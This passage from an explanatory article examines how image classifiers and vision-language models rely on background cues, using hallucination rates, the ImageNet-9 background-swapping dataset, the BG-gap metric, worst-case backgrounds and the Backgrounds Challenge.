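The table gives hallucination rates for 100 ImageNet classes and for the everyday objects in COCO, a set of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of objects.

| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
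| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The models wrongly answered "yes" roughly 5 to 26 times as often when the cue was present. Even so, they correctly answered "no" to most of these pictures.

Some of the apparent hallucinations may be correct answers. An ImageNet picture with a different label can still contain the object in question, and is more likely to if it also contains something that usually appears with that object. The researchers recognised this problem in COCO, where they dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because annotators had often failed to mark them, but it could still affect the ImageNet rates.

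Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest model in the table. It did worse than the older Qwen2-VL on ImageNet but better on COCO, so the results show no clear progress. Hosseini and colleagues advise against using their results to compare models directly, and each model was tested with the cues that affected it most. The version of Qwen3.5 they tested has only nine billion parameters and may not represent the largest systems of 2026.

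Cues also mattered when the object was present. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of COCO objects in pictures with the strongest cue and 67.6% in pictures without it, while Qwen3.5 recognised 96.9% and 86.4%. Part of this difference may have other causes, because an object photographed away from its usual surroundings may also be smaller, partly hidden or seen from an odd angle.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the objects from the images. Like vision transformers, these models work with tokens, so the researchers could delete the tokens covering the object before the model processed them, rather than painting over the object. They tested three models on Hard ImageNet and COCO, and also on completely black pictures.

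| Model | Hard ImageNet, with cue | Hard ImageNet, without cue | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 31.5% | 20.4% | 34.8% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 45.7% | 34.6% | 40.0% | 16.4% |

These rates are much higher than those for intact pictures. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar input, since the models had not been trained on pictures with missing tokens. Another explanation is that each picture originally contained the object, so the whole setting suits it even where the cue under study is missing. Parts of the object may also have survived at the edges of patches. Missing input alone does not make the models report the object, because on black pictures LLaVA never did so and the other two models did so in less than 7% of cases.

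The researchers also used Spurious ImageNet, which allows a rough comparison with classifiers that must choose a label. In pictures with a strong cue, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA reported the missing object 9.5%, 11.0% and 12.5% of the time. For every photograph in that dataset, at least two of four classifiers had predicted the missing object's label. Being able to answer "no" probably explains some of the difference. But the comparison can't show how much, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs to mislead those four classifiers, and the language models also differ from them in size and training.

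Changing the question did not solve the problem. When a prompt warned about misleading backgrounds and asked for a description of all the objects, hallucination rates on these pictures rose, with LLaVA's going from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a description before posing the yes-or-no question lowered LLaVA's rate to 5.6%, but it also made the model more inclined to say "no" in general. As a result, the model missed more real objects, and its recognition rate on Hard ImageNet pictures without the cue fell from 85.2% to 72.0%.

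Part of the dependence on cues seems to arise before the language model receives the question. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each Hard ImageNet class on the output of a vision encoder, the component that converts the picture into numbers. These classifiers use no language, and they recognised objects about six percentage points more often when the cues were strong, close to the 5.9-point gap for Qwen2-VL.

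## ImageNet-9: the same objects on matching and mismatched backgrounds

Measuring how much the background helps or harms classification when the object is visible requires keeping the object and changing its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 for this comparison and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2021. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of an insect as "insect" both before and after the insect was removed, but not when the insect appeared alone on a black background.

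### Building the dataset

The comparison requires photographs with the object marked. ImageNet has bounding boxes for fewer than half of its training images, which leaves too few per class to train networks on the original labels. The researchers therefore merged classes that share an ancestor in WordNet. The nine merged classes cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes: dogs (116 original classes), birds (52), vehicles (42), reptiles (36), other carnivores (35), insects (27), musical instruments (26), primates (20) and fish (16).

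The researchers then randomly discarded images from the larger classes until each class had 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Because the classes are equal in size, always answering "dog" is no more accurate than guessing at random, whereas always answering "mammal" beats random guessing on Zhu and colleagues' 127 classes.

Every picture has exactly one bounding box. The researchers made background-only pictures by erasing everything inside the box, leaving out pictures in which it filled more than 90% of the frame. To move an object onto another background, they needed its outline, which ImageNet's annotations do not include, so they used GrabCut, a segmentation algorithm from 2004. GrabCut starts from a rectangle and treats everything outside it as background. It then compares the colours inside and outside to find a boundary that separates them and follows visible edges, and repeats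 these steps as its estimate of the colours improves. This works well when the object and background differ in colour, as with a red bird against the sky, but badly when they are similar, as with a toad on dead leaves.

The researchers dropped pictures on which GrabCut failed. They also checked the test pictures by hand and removed cut-outs that included a lot of background or missed the object. Networks trained on cut-out objects therefore learned from rougher cut-outs than those in the test.

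The result is one set of unchanged photographs and seven processed versions. In their names, BG stands for background, FG for foreground, B for black and T for tiled.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Bounding box filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Bounding box filled with tiled background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Object's outline filled with black | Unchanged |
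| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class |

To make the tiled fill, the researchers took the largest horizontal or vertical strip entirely outside the bounding box, repeated it until it covered the whole picture, and copied the result into the box to cover the object. They avoided neural inpainting because an inpainting program may have learned the associations under study. For example, it might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

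The three mixed versions also use the tiled pictures as backgrounds. Without the tiling, the black area left by removing the original object would remain beside the new one.

For Mixed-Next, the researchers numbered the classes from one to nine and put each object on a background from the next class, using class one backgrounds for class nine. If the numbers follow the order they list the classes in, dogs appear on bird backgrounds and fish on dog backgrounds.

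They also assembled a larger training set, IN-9L, from all the ImageNet photographs in the 370 classes, with or without boxes. It is about four times the size of the small training set. The researchers' blog post gives results for networks trained on "IN-9", but according to the table in their paper, those networks were trained on IN-9L.

### Scores on backgrounds alone

A ResNet-50 trained on tiled backgrounds classified 50.25% of the tiled test pictures and 49.06% of the original photographs correctly. But the network trained on blacked-out boxes was twelve percentage points less accurate on the original photographs than on blacked-out test pictures. Tiling probably explains some of the difference, since a network trained on tiled pictures does not learn to rely on a black rectangle.

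The network trained on No-FG pictures scored 70.91% on the No-FG test set, but the black area in those pictures has the shape of the object, so the score does not measure the background alone.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ten convolutional networks trained on whole photographs. Five were pretrained on all thousand ImageNet classes, and the researchers trained the other five on IN-9L.

| Network | Trained on | Original | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap (points) |
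|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 95.8% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
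| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 95.7% | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 97.2% | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16 | IN-9L | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

On tiled backgrounds, the networks trained on IN-9L scored close to the 50% achieved by a network trained only on such backgrounds. The pretrained networks scored only 12% to 21%, with EfficientNet barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine classes.

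That comparison may be unfair to the pretrained networks, because they choose from a thousand labels, 630 of which belong to none of the nine classes. If the scoring counts any of those 630 as an error, a random guess would be right only 4.1% of the time, since the average ImageNet-9 class covers 41 of the thousand labels. EfficientNet's 11.9% would then be nearly three times chance. A pretrained network that answered "seashore" for a beach with the bird removed would be marked wrong, while a network trained on IN-9L has no such label to choose. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from their label lists.

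### The background gap

Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as

$$\text{BG-gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same isolates the effect of the background's class better than comparing it with the original photographs. Mixed-Rand pictures differ from the originals in much more than the background's class. A pasted object may have rough edges and a thin fringe of its old surroundings, and GrabCut may have cut off a leg or a tail. The new background contains a tiled patch, and the object may end up somewhere implausible, such as a car in mid-air. Each of these can cause an error even if the network doesn't use the background's class. Mixed-Same pictures have these defects to about the same degree, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of their effect.

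The cancellation is not perfect. A fringe of grass around a dog blends into another lawn but stands out against the sea, so the same flaw may lower accuracy more in Mixed-Rand. The fringe could also raise accuracy there by leaving a clue to the right class in an image whose background is supposed to mislead.

The strange look of pasted objects is unlikely to be the main reason the networks fall back on the background. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Same pictures, so that it saw pasted objects throughout its training. It scored 74.40% on Mixed-Same and 51.36% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 23.0 points. Familiarity with pasted objects did not reduce the gap, which was 20.2 points when the same design was trained on the unedited photographs of the small training set.

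The gap is an average over randomly chosen backgrounds. Models fail much more often when each background is chosen to be as harmful as possible. In the published version of the study, Xiao and colleagues report that these adversarial backgrounds can make models misclassify up to 88% of images.

### Following one network through the test

The next table gives the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the small set of original photographs and the other on IN-9L.

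| Test version | Trained on the small set | Trained on IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95% | 96.32% |
| Mixed-Same | 73.80% | 89.90% |
| Only-FG | 63.23% | 84.12% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.58% | 75.60% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.77% | 71.21% |
| Only-BG-T | 40.54% | 43.60% |

The accuracy of the network trained on IN-9L falls by 6.4 points from Original to Mixed-Same, although the background still comes from the right class. Damage from cutting and pasting must account for some of this drop. But the object has also lost its own background, and the nine classes are so broad that a replacement from the same class can suit it poorly. For example, an ostrich may be placed over open sea taken from an albatross image. The drop therefore includes some loss of useful context and is not a pure measure of compositing artefacts.

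Accuracy falls by a further 14.3 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way on 4,050 test pictures. The object loses a background that supported the right answer and usually gains one that supports a wrong answer, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

The Only-FG pictures offer a rough way to do so, because a black background supports no class in particular. Accuracy on them was 84.1%, which is 5.8 points below Mixed-Same and 8.5 points above Mixed-Rand. If black were neutral, the 5.8 points would be the loss from removing the helpful background, and the 8.5 points would be the further loss from adding a misleading one. This split is only indicative, because plain black is unusual and Only-FG pictures have no tiled patches. Xiao and colleagues also tried blurring the background, which leaves its colours and broad layout. Ordinary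 networks did better on these pictures than on Only-FG but worse than on Mixed-Same.

The last drop, from Mixed-Rand to Mixed-Next, is 4.4 points. The background's class is chosen at random in Mixed-Rand, so some objects still get a background from their own class, which never happens in Mixed-Next.

### Correcting for accidental matches

The accidental matches make the BG-gap smaller than the true difference between matching and mismatched backgrounds, and the size of the correction is easy to work out. Let $s$ be the accuracy with a background from the object's own class and $m$ the average accuracy with a background from one of the other eight. If all nine classes are equally likely, the accuracy on Mixed-Rand is

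$$r = \tfrac{1}{9}s + \tfrac{8}{9}m.$$

Subtracting both sides from $s$ gives

$$s - r = \tfrac{8}{9}(s - m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s - m = \tfrac{9}{8}(s - r).$$

The true difference is nine-eighths of the BG-gap. For the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, the BG-gap is 14.3 points and the true difference is 16.1. Across the ten networks, the BG-gap ranges from 6.0 to 22.0 points and the true difference from 6.8 to 24.8. Both measures rank the networks in the same order because the factor is the same for every network.

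The derivation depends on how the researchers chose the backgrounds. Their paper describes a random background from a random class, while their blog post describes the background of a different random image. In a balanced test set, the two procedures are nearly equivalent. A random class matches the object's class one time in nine, or 11.11%, while a different random image matches it 11.09% of the time, because 449 of the remaining 4,049 images share the object's class.

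The same equation predicts what Mixed-Next should show if all mismatches were equally harmful. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{9r - s}{8} = \frac{9(75.60) - 89.90}{8} = 73.8\%.$$

The measured figure is 71.2%. Removing the accidental matches therefore explains about 1.8 of the 4.4 points, and the other 2.6 are probably due to the nine pairings in Mixed-Next being harder than average. The network trained on the small set falls short by nearly the same amount, scoring 48.8% against a predicted 51.1%.

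With these classes, some pairings of object and background should be more mismatched than others. A dog on a background from the "carnivore" class may be standing in a garden where someone photographed a cat, which is hardly a mismatch compared with a fish on a street. Mixed-Next uses only nine of the 72 ways to combine an object with a background from another class, so a different numbering of the classes could have produced a noticeably different score. Mixed-Rand is therefore the better basis for comparing networks.

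### How many photographs need their background?

To find out which individual pictures depend on the background, which averages don't show, Xiao and colleagues looked at three predictions for each test photograph. They used the prediction on Original to check whether the network could classify the whole picture, the one on Mixed-Rand as a proxy for classifying the object alone, and the one on Only-BG-T as a proxy for classifying the background alone. They sorted the photographs into five categories based on these predictions.

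| Category | Original | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and object required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and object fool | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Same result as Mixed-Rand | Same result as Original | Either |

About 35% of the pictures fell into the two "required" categories for a network trained on the small set of original photographs. The researchers concluded that standard models need the background to classify a large part of the test set correctly. The background misled the network in only about 3% of the pictures, where the network gave the same wrong class for the whole photograph and for its background alone. The backgrounds in these pictures were confusing to look at.

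The 35% is the share of photographs that the network classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly after the object moved to a random background. The background-only prediction divides this group in two but does not change its size. The figure includes every error that cutting and pasting caused, because the comparison starts from the original photographs and not from Mixed-Same.

The published accuracies roughly agree with the 35% figure. This network's accuracy was 32.4 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Original, slightly less than 35 because a few pictures changed from wrong to right. Its accuracy was 12.2 points lower on Mixed-Same than on Original, so at least 12% of the photographs changed from right to wrong even though their new backgrounds came from the correct class. By the logic of the sorting, those photographs would also "need the background".

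That leaves 20.2 points, the network's BG-gap, or 22.7 after the nine-eighths correction. A better estimate is that the background's class affects the result for between a fifth and a quarter of the photographs. The share that the network can classify correctly only with their original backgrounds could be higher, because some of the 12 points may come from losing a well-matched scene, such as the albatross's sea.

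For some of the remaining pictures, it is also too strong to say that the network needed the original background. A network may recognise a dog on a plain background but answer "fish" when the dog appears under water. It then fails on Mixed-Rand because the new background misled it, even though it did not need the original one. This network lost 22.7 points when the background was black, about ten fewer than when the background came from a random class. Each object also appeared on only one random background, and the network might have classified a borderline picture correctly on another.

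The 35% also comes from a fairly weak network, with 86% accuracy on the original photographs. For the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, the equivalent share is at least 20.7%, the fall in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand, and at most 24.4%, the share of Mixed-Rand pictures it got wrong. These figures still include errors caused by pasting.

### Do better networks depend on backgrounds less?

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also had higher accuracy on every processed version, including backgrounds alone. But accuracy rose more slowly on backgrounds alone than on the mixed pictures, and the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand tended to shrink. They concluded that more accurate networks extract more information from backgrounds and are also less easily misled by them.

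These two findings are compatible. As the tractor-and-tram example showed, a classifier can use the background when the object is missing and still classify by the object when it is visible.

Of the two ResNet-50 networks, the one trained on four times as many photographs scored only three points higher on tiled backgrounds (43.6% versus 40.5%) but 22 points higher on Mixed-Rand. Most of what it learned from the extra photographs must therefore have been about the objects.

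The researchers offered two explanations for the rising scores on backgrounds alone. Classifiers may need the background to reach their reported accuracy, or something in the network design or training procedure may favour background features. In the second case, better networks alone would not remove the dependence on backgrounds, and researchers would have to add a penalty or change the training method.

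How far networks have improved depends on the measure. Among those trained on IN-9L, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy falls from 22.0 points for AlexNet to 13.0 for VGG16. However, VGG16 makes far fewer errors to begin with. Moving from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand raises AlexNet's error rate from 23.8% to 45.8%, a factor of 1.9, and VGG16's from 9.0% to 22.0%, a factor of 2.4. Among the pretrained networks, the factor ranges from 1.3 to 1.6 with no clear trend. So a mismatched background causes fewer additional errors in a better network, but not a smaller proportional increase. The difference in points shows how many more pictures a network will misclassify, but it is weak evidence that newer designs handle backgrounds in a fundamentally different way.

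### The smaller gap of pretrained networks

The pretrained networks had gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for those trained on IN-9L. Two designs appear in both groups. ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 points when pretrained and 14.3 when trained on IN-9L, and Wide ResNet-50 had gaps of 8.7 and 12.6 respectively.

Xiao and colleagues describe the pretrained networks as less dependent on backgrounds and tested two possible reasons, the first being the number of labels. A network that must distinguish a beagle from a basset hound has to rely on the dog itself, since both breeds appear against similar backgrounds. The researchers selected 16 original classes for each of the nine merged ones, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same photographs using between nine and 144 labels. The network trained with 144 labels had a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than the network trained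 with nine, and it was less accurate on the original photographs.

The second possible reason was the amount of training data. The researchers trained networks on subsets of these photographs, from a quarter to four times the size of the small training set, and the gap hardly changed. Training on images with small worst-case changes to the pixels, a common defence against manipulated inputs, did not help either. Only training on Mixed-Rand pictures produced a smaller gap than pretraining on ImageNet. The researchers left the question open and suggested that data from ImageNet's other classes might matter.

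Their other results make the conclusion about training data less certain. The ResNet-50 trained on the small set had a gap of 20.2 points, while the one trained on IN-9L, which has four times as much data, had a gap of 14.3. The experiment with subsets used a different selection of classes and a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step), and either could explain the disagreement. More data may well reduce the gap under some training conditions.

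It is also doubtful that pretraining made these networks more robust. On Mixed-Rand, where the background usually misleads, the pretrained ResNet-50 and the one trained on IN-9L scored about the same, at 76.3% and 75.6%. On Mixed-Same, the pretrained network scored 82.3%, against 89.9% for the other. The pretrained network's gap between the two versions is smaller mostly because it did worse when the background matched. The pretrained Wide ResNet-50 scored lower than the one trained on IN-9L on both versions.

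The pretrained networks seem to lose more accuracy from the pasting itself. The pretrained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points between Original and Mixed-Same, compared with 6.4 for the version trained on IN-9L. The thousand-label list could be responsible here too. If odd-looking pictures make a network more likely to choose one of the 630 labels outside the nine classes, it loses accuracy on every mixed version. This effect would not have shown up in the experiment with 144 labels, because all 144 belonged to the nine classes. Restricting the pretrained networks to the 370 relevant labels and measuring the gap again would test this explanation.

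### Later uses of the method

In 2025, *ImageNet-BG* extended background swapping to newer networks, including vision transformers. Its toolkit places cut-out objects from ImageNet-S, the same source of masks that Bersch and colleagues used, on real scenes, photographs of textures, plain white, plain black or random noise. People also judged the quality of the transferred backgrounds. Many networks lost considerable accuracy, and even the most robust, a large ConvNeXt, declined by up to 6.4% on real backgrounds.

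A loss of that size is hard to interpret without a control like Mixed-Same, where the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L lost 6.4 points when objects were pasted onto other backgrounds of the right class. The two tests use different classes and cut-outs, so the matching losses are a coincidence, but the Mixed-Same result shows that pasting alone can cause a decline this large.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use ImageNet-9 to study at what point inside a network the influence of a background becomes impossible to undo. They need pairs of pictures that differ in one cue, so they match a Mixed-Same picture, which contains the supporting background, with a Mixed-Rand picture, which shows the object without it. They use Only-FG as a stricter reference.

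The procedure runs both pictures through the same network. At a chosen layer $l$, the researchers take the internal values computed for the first picture and replace those at the location of the cue with the values from the second. They then let the network finish its calculation. Let $z_c(x)$ be the score of the originally predicted class for the first picture, $z_c(x')$ its score for the second, and $z_c^{(l)}$ its score after the replacement. They measure

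$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')}.$$

A value near 1 means replacing the values at that layer has the same effect as changing the picture. A value near 0 means the replacement makes almost no difference, because information from the cue has already reached other parts of the network.

ImageNet-9 is a supplementary test in this study. The main results come from two other composite datasets: Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars, in which both the scene and an accompanying object can mislead the model. Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, $W_l$ eventually fell to a low value and stayed there, typically a little under two-thirds of the way through the network. These percentages exclude pictures in which the cue had no noticeable effect.

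Mixed-Rand is an imperfect reference for this purpose because it replaces a supporting background with a random one, which usually favours another class but favours the same class in one case in nine. $W_l$ therefore measures how well the replacement reproduces a change of background, which is not quite the same as removing the background's influence. Only-FG avoids the competing scene, but its black fill may have its own effects.

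If the pattern holds for ordinary photographs, it limits what researchers can learn by deleting background patches inside a vision transformer. Deleting them in an early layer removes most of what the network has computed from the lake. By the late layers, the fish patches and the class token already contain information from the lake, so the prediction could stay the same after the deletion even if it depended heavily on the lake.

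## Worst-case backgrounds and the Backgrounds Challenge

In Mixed-Rand, each object gets one randomly chosen background. Xiao and colleagues also tested backgrounds chosen to mislead the network. They pasted each cut-out object onto backgrounds from other classes and counted the object as vulnerable if at least one of them made the network predict the background's class. For example, if a dog is pasted onto a pond from a fish image, the prediction "fish" counts as a success, but "vehicle" does not, because it is not the background's class.

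For a ResNet-50, 87.5% of the objects were vulnerable, which the published abstract rounds to 88%. With $f(o, b)$ for the network's answer to object $o$ on background $b$, $c$ for the class of either, and $N$ for the number of objects, the vulnerable share is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\;\max_{b:\,c(b)\neq c(o)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(o,b) = c(b)\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if at least one background makes the statement true.

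### The strength of a single background

The attack success rate describes one background instead of one object. It is the share of objects from other classes to which the network gives the background's class:

$$\text{ASR}(b) = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{o:\,c(o)\neq c(b)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(o,b) = c(b)\right],$$

where $N_b$ is the number of those objects.

Xiao and colleagues give the most detail for backgrounds from insect photographs, tested on a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L. The strongest background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and 66.55% were misclassified this way with at least one insect background. A few backgrounds were far more effective than the rest. Results for the other eight classes were similar.

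The 52% is in some ways more striking than the 87.5%, because a single background made the network misclassify half of the dogs, cars, fish and other objects placed on it. But ranking backgrounds by success also favors faulty ones. A background that still contained an insect would rank very high, so the researchers' hand check of the test pictures is especially important here. The network may also classify some small or badly cut objects as insects whatever the background, and each of those would count as a success for every insect background. One could correct for this by subtracting the share of the same objects that the network classifies as insects on plain black.

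### Why a larger search finds more failures

Suppose every background misleads the network about a given object with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ backgrounds succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5% and 60 backgrounds, this is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%, so an object that the network classifies correctly on 19 out of 20 backgrounds would almost certainly count as vulnerable. The test set has 450 pictures per class, so a search through all of its mismatched backgrounds would try 3,600 for each object, and even very rare failures would be enough to make an object count as vulnerable.

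| Chance that one background succeeds | 1 tried | 10 tried | 60 tried | 450 tried | 3,600 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 36% | 97% |

Independence is an idealisation, and the insect results are far from it. If both insect percentages refer to the same objects, the strongest background alone accounts for 52 of the 66.55 points, and all the others add fewer than 15 because they mostly succeed on the same objects as the strongest one.

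One reason is that objects differ. A large, sharp dog may be classified correctly on nearly any background, while a tiny, blurred one may be misclassified on many. If $p_o$ is the chance of failure for object $o$, the expected vulnerable share is $1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p_o)^n]$, averaged over objects. This is never more than the simple formula $1-(1-p)^n$ gives for the average $p$, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$. As $n$ grows, the share approaches the proportion of objects for which $p_o$ is above zero. A very large search therefore measures how many objects have some weakness, however rare, but not how often that weakness matters.

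The 87.5% figure therefore doesn't show how often the network fails on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L misclassified 24.4% of the objects on random backgrounds and 3.7% of the original photographs, and many of those errors may be unrelated to the background.

The worst-case figure discards a lot of information. A program that answers "dog" for every picture is wrong about every non-dog object, so eight-ninths of the objects, or 88.9%, count as vulnerable. By this measure, the ResNet-50 is barely better than that program, although it classifies about three-quarters of the objects correctly on random backgrounds. The measure is appropriate when an opponent can choose the background or when a single failure would be unacceptable. Average accuracy over random backgrounds is more informative for comparing networks in ordinary use.

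### The public challenge

Xiao and colleagues released their test sets with a public competition, the Backgrounds Challenge. *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021), which used the challenge to test new network designs, describes it as a set of foregrounds and a set of backgrounds. A network's score is its accuracy when each object is left unchanged but its background is replaced with an adversarially chosen one from another image. The paper gives chance accuracy as 11.1%.

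That description fits two procedures. The first runs a new search for each network and counts an object as correct only if the network classifies it correctly on every background. The second uses a reference network to choose a background for each object in advance, then tests every network on the same images. Chance accuracy of 11.1% fits the second procedure. Under the first, a program that guessed anew for each image would score almost zero, because it would eventually guess wrong on almost every object. Only a program that always gave the same answer would score 11.1%.

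The choice of procedure changes what a score means. On fixed pictures, the reference network does badly because the pictures were chosen to fool it, and a network with the same weaknesses would do nearly as badly. A network with completely different weaknesses would do about as well as it does on randomly mismatched backgrounds, which is around 75% for a ResNet-50. The score therefore depends on both robustness and similarity to the reference network, so a new design can score higher just by making different mistakes. A low score on fixed pictures is good evidence that a network is easily misled, but a network with a high score might still do badly on backgrounds chosen to fool it.

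Scores also depend on how a network's output over a thousand labels is converted into one of nine answers. *DECAF* (Lei You, August 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the labels belonging to each of the nine classes and compares the totals, so a network doesn't automatically lose a point when its top label lies outside those classes. That penalty may have affected the earlier ImageNet-9 results. The study audited 72 networks using the official files, including the challenge backgrounds, six years after their release.

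Papers don't always use the competition's name to mean adversarial backgrounds. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) uses "ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge" for the ordinary versions of the dataset, such as Mixed-Rand and Only-BG-T. An accuracy of 75% under that name would be unremarkable if the backgrounds were random, but if they were adversarial, it would be far above any score in the table below.

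### Scores on adversarial backgrounds

The table gives challenge accuracies for ResNet-50 networks from two papers. The figures for *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) come from a benchmark listing, Wizwand's *Image Classification on Background Challenge (BGC)*.

| ResNet-50 training | Paper | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | *Re-labeling ImageNet* | January 2021 | 25.9% |
| ReLabel | *Re-labeling ImageNet* | January 2021 | 34.6% |
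| ReLabel and CutMix | *Re-labeling ImageNet* | January 2021 | 34.1% |
| ReLabel, CutMix and extra data | *Re-labeling ImageNet* | January 2021 | 36.0% |
| Comparison network | *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* | March 2021 | 32.7% |

ReLabel changes the labels used in training. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph but keeps the label of the whole, so a crop of empty lake can be labeled "tench". ReLabel ties several labels to places in the photograph, so that each crop is labeled by what it contains. This should weaken the link between lakes and tench. The challenge score rose by 8.7 points, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by only 1.4. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels, raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by a further 1.3 points but did not improve the challenge score.

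The two ResNet-50 networks without ReLabel differ by 6.8 points, nearly as much as the gain from ReLabel. They share an architecture, so the difference must come from the training or from the two papers' test procedures. It is therefore risky to attribute differences of a few points to a network's design.

In the 2021 paper *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers*, ResNet-50 beat the tested versions of ViT, the original vision transformer, on the Backgrounds Challenge. The paper infers that transformers unintentionally attend more to backgrounds. Its own transformer, PiT, shrinks its grid of patches in the later layers, much as a convolutional network does. PiT also beat ViT on the challenge, though the two were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet.

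*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compared ViT with BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, on ImageNet-9 and on vulnerable foregrounds. ViT did better than BiT on both, but worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. A possible explanation given in the paper is that cutting the picture into small patches loses local detail. ResNet-50 beat ViT but BiT did not, so the results do not show that convolution itself protects against misleading backgrounds, or support a simple ranking of the two kinds of network. The results are also five years old, and both kinds have changed a great deal since.

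### Designed and generated backgrounds

Searching existing photographs only finds scenes that someone has photographed, but researchers can also alter a background or make a new one. An early example, *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), changes the pixels around the object to mislead the network, then adds the altered pictures to the training set. The paper concludes that convolutional networks are often too sensitive to the background and that this training, which takes little computation, makes them more accurate and robust. Altering pixels tests something different from changing the scene, because the network's classification can change even when a person still sees the same lake.

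*ImageNet-E* (2023), a test set of edited ImageNet pictures, includes backgrounds that people chose for their busy textures: leopard print, checks, stripes and the "eight diagrams" of Chinese tradition. Ordinary background changes lowered accuracy by up to 13.34 points, while the textured backgrounds lowered it by up to 35.52. On the eight diagrams, every network trained for robustness to other changes did worse than a standard ResNet-50.

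Choosing the worst of a few textures is also a search, but a much milder one. Every object gets the same texture, and the accuracy is an average over all of them, so one unlucky pairing hardly affects the result. The 35.52 points are therefore more like an attack success rate than like the 87.5%. Leopard print complicates the test because "leopard" is an ImageNet class, so a network that answers "leopard" has recognised something that is in the picture.

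*ObjectCompose* (2024) puts objects on altered backgrounds, including colourful and adversarial ones. In some of its examples, EVA-CLIP, a very large model trained on images and captions, misclassifies objects on colourful backgrounds. Even a much stronger model therefore still has such weaknesses, though hand-picked examples cannot show how common they are.

Searching thousands of backgrounds for every object takes a lot of computation, and the audit of 72 networks suggests a possible shortcut. Lei You took pairs of pictures with the same object on a matching and a random background, and revealed both in nine stages from a shared blurred image. In some pairs, the network's probability for the true class differed by less than 0.02 between the finished pictures, but further changes to the background, such as blur, noise or shuffled patches, could still alter the prediction. The study's "fragility"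 score, the average difference between the two pictures during the reveal, identified these sensitive cases with an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.433 for the plain size of the response.

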